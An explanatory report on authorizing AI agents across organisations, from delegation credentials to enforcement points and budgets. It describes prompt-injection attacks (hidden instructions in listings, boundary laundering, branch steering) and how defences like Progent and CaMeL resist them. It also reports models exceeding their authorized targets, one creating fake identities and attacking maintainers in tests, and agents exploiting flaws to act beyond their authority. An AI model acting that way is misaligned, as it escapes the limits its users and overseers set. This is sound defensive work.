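A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its subject keeps and shows to others, much as Mara shows a passport. The airline doesn't need an account with whoever issued it. Mara's employer could give her a credential confirming that she works there, and she could sign a second one that names the assistant's key and sets out her limits. The booking would then go like this:

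1. The airline states what it needs to know, for example that Mara is an employee of a company with a corporate fare.
2. The assistant presents both credentials and reveals only the relevant fields.
3. The airline checks the employer's signature, then checks Mara's signature with the key in the employer's credential.
4. The assistant proves that it has the private key named in Mara's credential.
5. The airline consults a published list to see whether anyone has withdrawn either credential.

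To allow selective disclosure, the issuer adds a random value to each field, hashes the two together, and signs the hashes instead of the fields. The random values prevent anyone from guessing a hidden field from its hash. Mara's assistant can send the airline her employer's name and its random value without revealing her job title, and the airline checks that they produce the signed hash. According to the charter of the IETF group that maintains OAuth, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the group is completing standards for this method and for the lists that show whether a credential is still valid.

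This is the most private of the five designs in one respect, because the employer needn't learn where Mara uses the credential. The airline and the hotel could still match their records of her, though, since both would see the same signature. The airline also needs a list of issuers whose credentials it trusts, although it doesn't need a shared provider.

### The nine requirements

Reece lists requirements that any solution should meet, numbered R1 to R9, and finds that no widely deployed mechanism meets all of them. The draft discusses types of mechanism and doesn't grade individual designs, so the grades below come from comparing each design's rules with the requirements.

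| Requirement | Identity chaining | ID-JAG | OpenID Federation | SPIFFE federation | Verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: each delegation narrows the grant, and the airline can check this from what it receives | No | No | No | No | Only with added rules |
| R2: the two organisations need no agreement specific to this dealing | No | No | Yes, under a shared anchor | No | Yes, if the airline recognises the issuer |
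| R3: the airline can decide without calling the organisation that issued the grant | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has stored the chain | Yes | Yes |
| R4: the caller proves that it holds the right key | Optional | Optional | For organisations only | Yes, with certificates | Optional |
| R5: the airline can check that no intermediary has changed whom the agent acts for | No | For one step | No | No | For one step |
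| R6: the agent's grant and the person's own rights must both allow the action | Possible | Possible | No | No | Possible |
| R7: the airline can verify withdrawals and knows how old its information is | Partly | Partly | For membership only | For software only | Yes, with a status list |
| R8: each organisation's records resist tampering and fit together afterwards | No | No | No | No | No |
| R9: the design works with formats and connections already in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

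Identity chaining fails R1 because, as with Token Exchange, the airline has to trust the server to have narrowed the grant correctly. The attenuating tokens described earlier were designed to meet R1 and R4, so an airline could check the grant with them and use OpenID Federation to recognise the company behind it. This combination would still not meet R8, because it doesn't produce a shared record of who did what.

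R6 guards against a confused deputy, such as an assistant that has valid permission to change bookings but uses it to change a stranger's. Identity chaining and ID-JAG give the airline enough information to check whose booking it is, but the airline has to make that check itself.

*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) applies the same list of requirements to two newer proposals. PEDIGREE carries a chain of narrowing tokens, and EMILIA carries proof that a named person approved an action. Rampalli also wrote PEDIGREE, so its favourable ratings warrant some caution, though the mapping openly reports failures. PEDIGREE meets R1 if every earlier token travels with the request. Both proposals meet R2 only conditionally, and neither meets R4 because both leave proof of possession to the underlying connection.

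Even a design that met all nine requirements could fail to prove that an agent stayed within its grant. Reece assumes that an agent can act only through the grant it presents. But if the assistant also has Mara's airline password, it can show a valid chain for a €420 flight and then log in as Mara and buy something else. A careful checker should therefore report only that the grant it saw was valid, not that the grant governed what the agent did.

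Reece has since added R10, which covers actions that need a person's approval at the moment they happen, such as the booking changes in Mara's envelope. The approval has to match the exact action and the person it is for, and the airline may rely on it only once. A refused request must not use up the approval. Otherwise an attacker could waste every approval Mara gave by sending requests that almost matched, while the system appeared from the airline's logs to be working correctly.

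Two teams have reported partial support for R10. Both can tie an approval to one exact action, but neither can yet include the rule "this needs approval" in the delegated grant. One of them keeps the rule in the settings of the service that receives the request. Mara's condition might therefore never reach the airline, which would then ask for her approval only if its own policy required it.

### First contact

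If Mara's assistant comes from a start-up the airline has never heard of, software can fetch the start-up's public key, but somebody still has to check who owns it.

The airline only has to do this once. When the start-up replaces its key, it can sign the new key with the old one and keep a linked history of all its keys, so the airline can follow the change. Reece accepts that the first step is never entirely safe.

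One method in Rampalli's mapping can make the first step easier to check. Each organisation publishes a signed history of its keys on its own website and records it in a public log. The airline then accepts more kinds of request as the history grows. It might let an unknown assistant search for fares on the first day and sell it tickets some months later. This seems sensible, but the evidence has limits. A web address proves only that someone controls it, and an endorsement is worthless until the airline decides to trust the endorser. Rampalli leaves high-stakes dealings between complete strangers as an open problem.

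R2 is also easy to meet in name only. If the airline's staff enter the start-up's key by hand before the first booking, the software needs no agreement at the time of the request, but only because the two companies made the agreement earlier. The requirements' author objected to this on the mailing list, and under the mapping, R2 is met only if the key arrives through a channel open to everyone.

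Registries help agents find each other, but a listing is not an endorsement. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanging messages and tasks, each agent describes itself in an "agent card". *The Identity Mesh* reports that version 1.0 added signed cards, which let a reader check who issued a card. A fraudulent airline could still validly sign its own card. The paper also points out that neither MCP nor A2A verifies the agent behind the connection or the delegations that led to it.

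### Contact policies in SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lets users control first contact with their agents. Each user registers with a central provider, then registers their agents there with a contact policy for each. The policy states which other agents may contact that agent and how often they may start a new exchange. Mara could allow only the airline's flight agent and the marketplace's hotel agent to contact her assistant.

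When the flight agent wants to contact Mara's assistant, it works roughly like this:

1. The flight agent asks the provider for the assistant's details.
2. The provider checks Mara's policy. If it allows the contact, the provider hands over the assistant's address and a one-time public key that the assistant had deposited earlier.
3. The two agents use their keys to compute a shared secret.
4. The assistant sends back an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
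5. The flight agent attaches the token to each message until the token runs out, and then returns to the provider for a new key.

The agents send messages directly to each other, and because one token covers many messages, they seldom have to wait for the provider. Syros, Suri and colleagues tested the system with agents in different parts of the world and with several language models, and measured little added delay and no loss in task performance. A longer-lived token reduces the delay further but gives a misbehaving agent more time before the provider can refuse it.

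SAGA controls who may talk to Mara's assistant, but its tokens have no field for an amount such as €900 or for free and busy times, so it would have to work alongside an authorization envelope. It also relies on a central provider that knows which agents contact each other. This brings back part of the privacy problem federation is meant to avoid.

### One permission, two meanings

The airline can verify every signature and still misunderstand what Mara allowed. Suppose the assistant's company has a "book" permission that covers only buying one new ticket, while the airline's "book" permission also covers changing and cancelling tickets. If the company's server copies the word into its statement, the assistant will be able to cancel Mara's flight, even though no one has broken a rule.

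Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that the issuer and the receiver must agree on what the statement's contents mean, but they leave the format and the agreement to the companies involved. This may be unavoidable in a standard meant for every industry, but it means two companies can both follow the standard and still fail to understand each other's statements.

Even with structured limits, companies can disagree about which fees count toward a maximum price. A federation could settle such cases by requiring its members to use a shared vocabulary for travel, but someone has to write that vocabulary and update it as airlines invent new fees.

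The safest response to anything the vocabulary doesn't cover is to refuse. R10 already requires this when the approval and the action use different formats. The companies need a declared mapping between the formats, and the airline must treat a missing or ambiguous mapping as a failed check. Applying the same rule to every permission would stop some bookings that Mara wanted, but that is probably better than letting the airline guess, as long as the assistant can ask her.

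### Where the standards stand

Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft of the general design had passed its reviews by August 2026 and was waiting for final editing before publication as a proposed internet standard. The OAuth working group has adopted the ID-JAG draft but not finished it, although companies are already shipping products that use it.

The OAuth working group's new charter, dated 4 June 2026, includes work on "complex delegation", meaning authorization for agents that act on behalf of users, sometimes across several organisations. The charter doesn't specify a design. According to the IETF's history of the charter, one member of the steering group asked during the review whether the working group would publish guidance on using existing OAuth for agents, and called for better error reporting and troubleshooting. Such improvements would help an airline, for example, find out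 why a booking failed three companies away.

Little is settled. At an IETF group meeting on 1 June, some participants wanted to extend OAuth and others wanted an entirely new mechanism, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). One argued that naming a user and an acting party is not enough to represent agents, and also saw a gap in auditing.

The WIMSE group, which works on identity for software that runs across several systems, is discussing many of the same questions. Reece's requirements and Rampalli's mapping are individual contributions, so neither commits the group to anything. Several other proposals overlap with them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) sent a draft on agent authorization to both groups in March. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) covers agents and MCP servers whose organisations each have their own identity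 providers and authorization servers. With so many drafts open, a company that builds on one now may well have to rebuild later.

MCP and A2A mostly reuse existing standards. MCP relies on OAuth and forbids a server from forwarding an agent's token to another service, so each new service needs its own token. A2A lets each agent declare which established method it accepts, such as OAuth or certificates on both ends of the connection. Operators don't always switch these methods on. *The Identity Mesh* cites 2026 scans by the security company Trend Micro that found about 12,000 MCP services visible on the public internet. More than 1,400 of them had no authentication, so anyone who found one could use it without answering any of the airline's five questions.

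In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and invites comments on what the project should cover.

Testing of whether different companies' products work together is only beginning. The OpenID Foundation has invited developers to an event at the Gartner Identity & Access Management Summit 2026 in Las Vegas to show that MCP software from different vendors can work together to secure agents, both within one company and between companies.

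## What stops an agent from exceeding its grant when it acts?

Even once Mara's bank has recognised her grant and the chain of agents that share it, the hotel agent still has to stay within its part. The easiest approach is to write the limits into the instructions of the model that runs the agent, for example "spend at most €400 and pay only the marketplace". Models usually comply, but tests from 2026 show that they sometimes don't, whether or not anyone is attacking them.

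### How often instructions fail

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people planted instructions in the emails, web pages and code that agents read. An attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. All 13 models failed at least occasionally, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew which action they wanted, which is more than most real attackers know, but they had only one turn to succeed.

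Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. The second figure matters more for Mara, whose agents spend most of their time reading text written by strangers.

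A single attack success rate can mislead, because results depend on the setting and on how long the attacker keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had resisted 6,000 attempts, still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

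Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. For example, a hotel listing might make the plausible claim that guests must pay a city deposit to a separate account.

Agents also exceed their authorization without an attacker. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But in independent tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities.

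Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model* that prompts are well suited to telling an agent what it should do but shouldn't be relied on to enforce it, because hostile text can mislead a model and a model can also take an unsafe action on its own. Enforcement belongs in software that the model can't override. For example, a network rule can block every connection except those to approved systems, regardless of the model's output.

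### One hotel payment

The assistant has given the hotel agent a grant to book one room for 10–12 March and pay the marketplace up to €400, until 18:00 on 15 December. The agent finds a room for €360 and asks the bank to pay. A careful bank would handle the request like this:

1. The enforcement point writes out the complete request: pay €360 from Mara's current account to the marketplace for one hotel booking. From here on, nothing may alter it.
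2. It verifies the delegation chain, including the signatures, the narrowing at each link and the hotel agent's proof that it holds the right key.
3. The decision point matches the operation and its arguments to the hotel agent's envelope.
4. The decision point returns an answer, which may be to allow the payment, refuse it or ask Mara.
5. The enforcement point records who asked, for what, under which grant, and what the answer was.
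6. It executes the request from step 1 and adds the outcome to the record.

If a hotel agent tries to book a €750 suite because of manipulative text in a listing, the payment fails at step 3. The bank doesn't need to know why the agent chose the suite, or even that an attack took place. Payment for a poor room at €390 would still go through, like the payment for the booking agent's overpriced flight.

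Step 1 keeps the bank from checking one thing and doing another. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe a deployed system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A single signature covering both fixed the problem. Silverlock's design likewise requires the component that executes a request to use the exact version that the decision point approved.

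The bank also needs a rule for when a check can't finish, for example because the decision point is down. Bucci and colleagues note that most systems let the request through, and argue that they should refuse it unless someone has deliberately justified an exception, as for emergency access. For Mara, a refusal means her hotel booking waits an hour. Bucci and colleagues also want the decision point and the enforcement point to stay separate. The enforcement point can then discard malformed requests before they reach the decision point, and an investigator can compare what the bank decided with what it did.

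The bank's own software has to produce the record in step 5. An agent's account of its actions is a useful supplement, but text that misled the agent into making a payment can also make its account of that payment wrong.

### Where to put the enforcement point

The bank is one of several places where a check can happen. Each gives a different view of the same payment.

| Location | What a check there can see | What it can't see |
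|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls | Each tool call, its arguments and the text that preceded it | What a remote service does with the call, or what other programs a tool starts |
| Gateway, a server that relays the agent's traffic | Where each request goes, and its contents if the gateway can decrypt them | Tools that run inside the agent, and the reason for a request |
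| Resource server, here the bank | The payment itself, the account and its owner | The listing the agent read, and anything it does at other services |
| Operating system | The files a program opens, the programs it starts and its network connections | The meaning of a connection: a payment of €360 looks like one of €3,600 |

In a federated errand, the bank's own check works whatever the marketplace's software does. A check in the hotel agent's runtime protects Mara only if the marketplace, which runs that agent, has installed it properly and nobody has tampered with it.

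However, the bank can protect only what it holds. If the assistant has read Mara's free and busy times and tries to send them to a stranger, the message doesn't pass through the bank or the calendar service. Only a check in the assistant's runtime, or at a gateway that can read the traffic, could stop it.

The lower levels catch actions that never appear as tool calls. A tool that converts a PDF might start another program that opens its own network connection. The runtime receives only one harmless call, but the operating system can detect the new program and deny it network access. Several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey work at these levels. AgentBound confines the processes that provide tools to an agent. ZTAC identifies the object a request refers to, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. Without this check, someone could get approval for a harmless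 file and swap in another before the agent opened it.

Silverlock recommends combining a check in the runtime with one on the network, so that a request that exploits a bug in the first still has to pass the second. The two should fail independently where possible, but they can't be fully independent because both need the agent's current limits. If they get these limits from a shared service, that service becomes a single point of failure, and both checks should block the agent when they can't reach it.

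### Credential brokers

An enforcement point is of little use if the agent also has a password that lets it bypass that point. A credential broker keeps passwords and tokens away from the model and uses them on the agent's behalf.

Suppose Mara wants loyalty points for her stay, and the hotel chain's website accepts only a username and password. The broker would work roughly as follows:

1. Mara stores the password with the broker.
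2. The hotel agent asks the broker to add her loyalty number to one particular booking.
3. The broker compares this request with the grant and confirms that the address belongs to the hotel chain.
4. The broker signs in, makes the change and returns the result without the password.

A prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal Mara's password, because the agent does not have it. The password normally gives access to everything in her website account, but the broker lets the agent use it only to add a loyalty number to one booking.

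Zhou and Zhang describe two systems, MiniScope and SUDP. MiniScope relays requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation, and the custodian of the credentials carries out only an operation that matches it. Silverlock's design replaces lasting credentials, where possible, with tokens that a broker issues for a single task. Each token expires when the task ends, and the runtime holds the key needed to use it.

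A broker hides the secret from the agent, but the agent can still ask the broker to use it. A broker that skips step 3 and attaches Mara's password to any request is a confused deputy, much like the Tymshare compiler. The broker also stores many people's credentials together, the arrangement that made the Drift theft so damaging.

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

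A language model does write the policy, starting from the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates an opening for attackers, because the model may read hostile text. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the current one, much as a bank compares a child grant with its parent. The change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no call that the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval. Applied to Mara's hotel booking, the process might run like this:

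1. From her request, the model writes a policy that allows hotel searches and one payment to the marketplace of up to €400.
2. The agent chooses a hotel. The model proposes to restrict the payment to that hotel, and the restriction takes effect at once.
3. A guest review contains an instruction to email Mara's itinerary to a stranger. The model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows email.
4. The solver finds that this would allow new calls, so Progent asks for approval.
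5. If the answer is no, the email call fails. The agent receives an explanation and can go on with the booking.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted prompt injections. Progent reduced the attack success rate against an agent running GPT-4o, an older model, from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. These results came from a deliberately weak configuration that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would see few requests.

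*Progent* also reports a test with a coordinating agent and six specialists, in which one shared policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously worked. All seven agents worked for the same user, and one checker inspected all their calls. Mara's agents belong to different companies, so each company would have to run its own checker.

The guarantee holds only if the policy is sound. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax restrictions. The solver detects when an update would relax restrictions, but someone then has to refuse the change, and people who approve permission prompts out of habit may approve it. Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions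 closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart.

Progent checks a call's arguments but not how the agent arrived at them. It makes the same decision about a payment to "Hotel Lindenhof" whether the name came from Mara or from an advertisement. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, restricts which sources may supply a sensitive argument. CaMeL, a system published in 2025, bases the agent's whole design on which sources may supply such arguments.

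### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the data that the tools return. It writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts answers from it, but can't call tools. For a hotel booking, the program might look like this:

```python
rooms = search_hotels("2027-03-10", "2027-03-12")
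choice = quarantined_model("Pick the cheapest room near the office", rooms)
book_and_pay(room=choice.id, amount=choice.price)
```

An instruction in a listing to email Mara's itinerary has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends email and the model that wrote it never reads the listing. The listing could still corrupt `choice` and make the agent book the wrong room. CaMeL's second defence addresses this risk. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, explains that the interpreter running the program labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. One policy might require the payee's name to come from Mara's own request. Another might prevent the assistant from sending anything derived from her calendar to anyone not allowed to see it.

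These protections apply to one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In its demonstration, three agents all ran CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data.

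Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Mara's assistant would risk it whenever it quoted a hotel listing in a message to another agent. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and another for data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model never sees. The interpreter enforces the separation and passes the labels along with the data.

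The evaluation covered five models, with 949 attacked runs per model under each arrangement, and measured the cost on AssetOpsBench, a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, all five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | −14.3 points |

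Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If the marketplace's search shows that every hotel requires a separate registration, an ordinary agent registers, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that. Some programs also continued with the wrong data, because an agent that couldn't retrieve the records it needed sometimes returned similar ones and the program didn't detect the substitution. Mara could end up with a room for 11–13 March as a result.

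Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the lost work depends on the model and the errand. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5, yet adding it reduced the work both models completed by about 14 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark, and participants in the public competition found a way past every model tested. For Mara's payment, the bank's check on the amount and payee adds almost no burden and limits how much she can lose. CaMeL's stricter separation makes more sense for her calendar, because a disclosure can't be undone.

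This approach would be harder to use between companies. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from a single parent, and left agents that deal with each other as equals to future work. The assistant's company would also need some reason to believe that the marketplace's interpreter keeps the data away from its planning model.

The tracking can still leak secrets. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a program that sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL's interpreter leaves the flag labelled as public, although anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. They found a second leak in the ordinary code that restarts a failed program. Each failure can reveal one bit about a secret, so an attacker who triggers enough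 restarts can recover all of it.

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every exception to the rules appears explicitly in the program. They give a computer-checked proof that untrusted input can't change the actions an observer sees except by preventing the program from finishing or through one of the explicit exceptions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved the number CaMeL completed, so LLMbda's gain over CaMeL is mostly that it can run its checks without that loss.

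### Agents in a logged-in browser

All the checks so far depend on the agent sending requests that a program can interpret, such as a payment request with a payee and an amount. Many agents instead operate websites the way people do, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. If the assistant works in Mara's own browser, she may already be signed in to her bank there.

The bank then receives a request from Mara's browser with her session cookie, the small file that keeps her signed in. Her narrow grant still exists, but the request doesn't include it, so the bank has no delegation chain to verify and no €400 limit to apply. In the terms of the token-exchange standard, the assistant is impersonating her, and it has all the authority she has on the site.

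The browser is also an easy place to attack an agent. Anthropic notes that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry hostile instructions, and that an agent that follows them can take many different actions in the browser. OpenAI says an attacker can target the agent in its Atlas browser instead of deceiving the user or exploiting a software flaw.

Rules on tool calls don't transfer well to agents that work through graphical interfaces. A call to `pay` with a payee and an amount has one meaning, but a click at a certain point on the screen might sign in, delete a file or buy a suite, depending on what is displayed there. Shi and colleagues list graphical interfaces among the things Progent can't yet handle.

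*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must write a program that handles whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed sign-in. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's ordinary tasks. Agents built on the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, while some small open models improved by up to 19%.

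Their design stops a web page from adding steps to the program, but a page can still influence which of the prepared branches runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the program looked for a notice to dismiss, the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, and then built attacks that exploit weaknesses in each.

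So far, companies have mainly shipped defences that make the model itself more resistant to attack. Anthropic tests its browser extension against an automated attacker that combines known techniques and adapts to the defences, and lists browser use among the areas where Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection improved most. Greater resistance makes successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't give the bank a limit to enforce.

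Other remedies restore a limit between the agent and the website. ceLLMate, described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, intercepts a browser's requests. Once someone has specified which requests on a given site amount to a purchase, the system can apply a rule about purchases regardless of what the agent clicked to make them. This suits browsers better than desktop programs, which have no common layer of requests to intercept, as Foerster and colleagues point out. SPIDES tracks labels from the elements of a page to the agent's typing and clicking, so that text from an advertisement can't determine what the agent enters in a payment form. Both are research systems, and ceLLMate needs a correct description of every site it covers.

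A simpler option is for Mara to give the assistant a separate browser profile signed in only to the marketplace, so that no page can lead it to her bank account. Her bank can also require her to confirm each payment in an app on her phone, as many European banks already do. Because this happens outside the browser, it works even if the bank mistakes the agent's clicks for Mara's, provided that the agent can't operate the phone too. But it also brings back the prompts that the envelope was supposed to reduce. An agent should therefore use a service's programming interface wherever one exists, and the browser only where there is none.

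### Two assumptions behind every check

Every check in this section assumes that the agent has no other route to the same result. The browser is the most obvious one, but there are others. Progent can run inside an agent's own code or as a separate server that relays the agent's requests. The server is easier to install because nobody has to change the agent, but it misses any built-in tools that don't send requests through it. A forgotten password in a configuration file also gives the agent an unchecked route. Agents may also look for such routes. Bucci and colleagues refer to documented cases in which agents found and exploited flaws in a system to act beyond their authority. An administrator therefore has to block every route that bypasses the enforcement point.

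The second assumption is that the enforcement point has a correct description of each tool. Suppose the marketplace offers a tool called `hold_room`, and the hotel agent's policy allows its use without restriction because the tool's description says holds are free. If some hotels charge a €50 deposit for a hold, the agent can spend money without making a call that the policy treats as a payment. The policy is right about payments and the checker applies it correctly, but both rely on a wrong description of the tool.

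Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts to reduce such errors. Each tool would come with a statement of the data it may read, the parties it may send data to and the changes it may make elsewhere. An enforcement point could then compare a call's possible effects with the grant. It would block useful work if a contract listed too many effects, and it would miss any effect the contract left out. Contracts also go out of date. If the marketplace starts forwarding guests' details to an analytics company, `hold_room` keeps its name and arguments, so calls that passed the checks before the change will still pass.

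## How are limits kept on the combined effect of many permitted actions?

Suppose Mara's assistant is authorized to spend up to €900, and it grants the flight agent up to €500 and the hotel agent up to €600. Each grant is smaller than the assistant's own, but together the two agents can spend €1,100 without either exceeding its limit.

Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that a shared budget isn't safe when each agent tracks only its own spending. Even careful flight and hotel agents could together overspend the budget, because neither knows what the other has spent. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and named limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

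### Keeping to €900

The assistant could divide the money in advance, with €500 for the flight and €400 for the hotel. The agents then can't exceed €900 even if they never communicate. However, this split also blocks a €350 flight with a €450 room, although together they cost only €800. Once the flight agent has paid €350, the assistant could move the unused €150 to the hotel agent, but that money has to come out of the flight agent's budget first. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that automatically deducts from an agent's budget whatever it transfers to another agent. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount.

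Mara's bank could instead keep a shared counter for the whole grant. After a €350 flight, €550 would remain, which is enough for the €450 room. The bank has to check the counter and reduce it in a single step. If it checks both agents' requests before it deducts either, a €500 flight and a €600 room both appear to fit. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) finds this gap between check and action in several common authorization systems, where one component decides whether to allow an action and another carries it out. Giving the first component a database of past actions doesn't close the gap.

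Showing agents the counter and trusting them to stop isn't enough. Heng tested this on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier were allowed 20 commands in total.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed shares of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

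The live count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, and enforcement didn't noticeably reduce the teams' progress. These results come from small samples from one model. In an earlier round, enforcement made no difference because the software counted something other than the commands. Mara's bank could make a similar mistake if it counted room prices toward the €900 but left out booking fees.

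Prices can change between the agent's request and the final charge, so the bank might reserve money before it pays. It could set aside €450 for a room, pay €430 and release the remaining €20. The assistant could also wait until it has found both the flight and the room, and then issue two single-use grants for exactly €350 and €450. The bank would still need to record which grants agents had used, so that each worked only once, and to keep the €900 counter in case a prompt injection led the assistant to issue more grants.

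| Method | Allows the €350 flight and €450 room? | When services must be in contact | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of €500 and €400 | Only if someone moves unused money | When money moves between agents | Money sits idle |
| Shared counter | Yes | At every payment | Simultaneous requests can overspend if checking and deducting are separate steps |
| Reservation | Yes | At every reservation | Money stays frozen while the outcome of a payment is unknown |
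| Single-use grants | Yes | When a service checks that a grant is unused | The assistant must know both prices first |

### When no reply arrives

Releasing reserved money too early can lead to overspending. Suppose Mara already has her €350 flight. The bank reserves €450 for a room and sends the payment to the marketplace, but no reply arrives. After a minute, the bank assumes the payment failed and releases the money, and the hotel agent books a different room for €450. If the first payment then goes through as well, Mara has spent €1,250 on the flight and two rooms.

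Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the waiting software can't tell a failed payment from a slow one (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*). In Zhu and Wang's design, the money stays reserved until the receiving service proves that the payment either went through or never will. Without that proof, the money may stay reserved permanently, and Mara might be unable to book a room she can afford.

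Giving each payment a unique number is a common precaution that lets the marketplace recognise and ignore a repeated request. In this example, the marketplace would still accept both payments, because the payments for the two rooms would have different numbers.

### Why tokens verified offline can't count

Using a token doesn't change its text or signature, and an agent can present copies of it to two services. The bank can verify Mara's token offline and still count her spending, because both payments pass through its own records. Two payment companies that accept the same token without contacting each other can't count her total spending. Each receives a valid €900 grant and can't tell whether the other has already accepted a payment.

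Zhu and Wang show that a better token format can't remove this limit. If two services lose contact and either may spend unassigned money, both can spend the same last euro. A service that must keep working while cut off therefore needs its own share in advance, which brings back the inflexible €500/€400 split.

Within a single program, copying is easier to prevent. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets and presents a design in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice. This prevents a parent agent from accidentally spending the part of its budget it has given away. The compiler doesn't control another company's software, so this wouldn't help with Mara's flight agent.

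### Harmful combinations

Unlike overspending, some harmful combinations of actions can't be detected by adding up amounts. Suppose Mara's employer lets an agent read confidential files and send email outside the company. Both permissions have good uses. If a prompt injection leads the agent to read a salary list and email it to a stranger, a check that considers each request separately may allow both steps. A list of approved recipients would stop this email, but it would also stop the agent from writing to a new customer.

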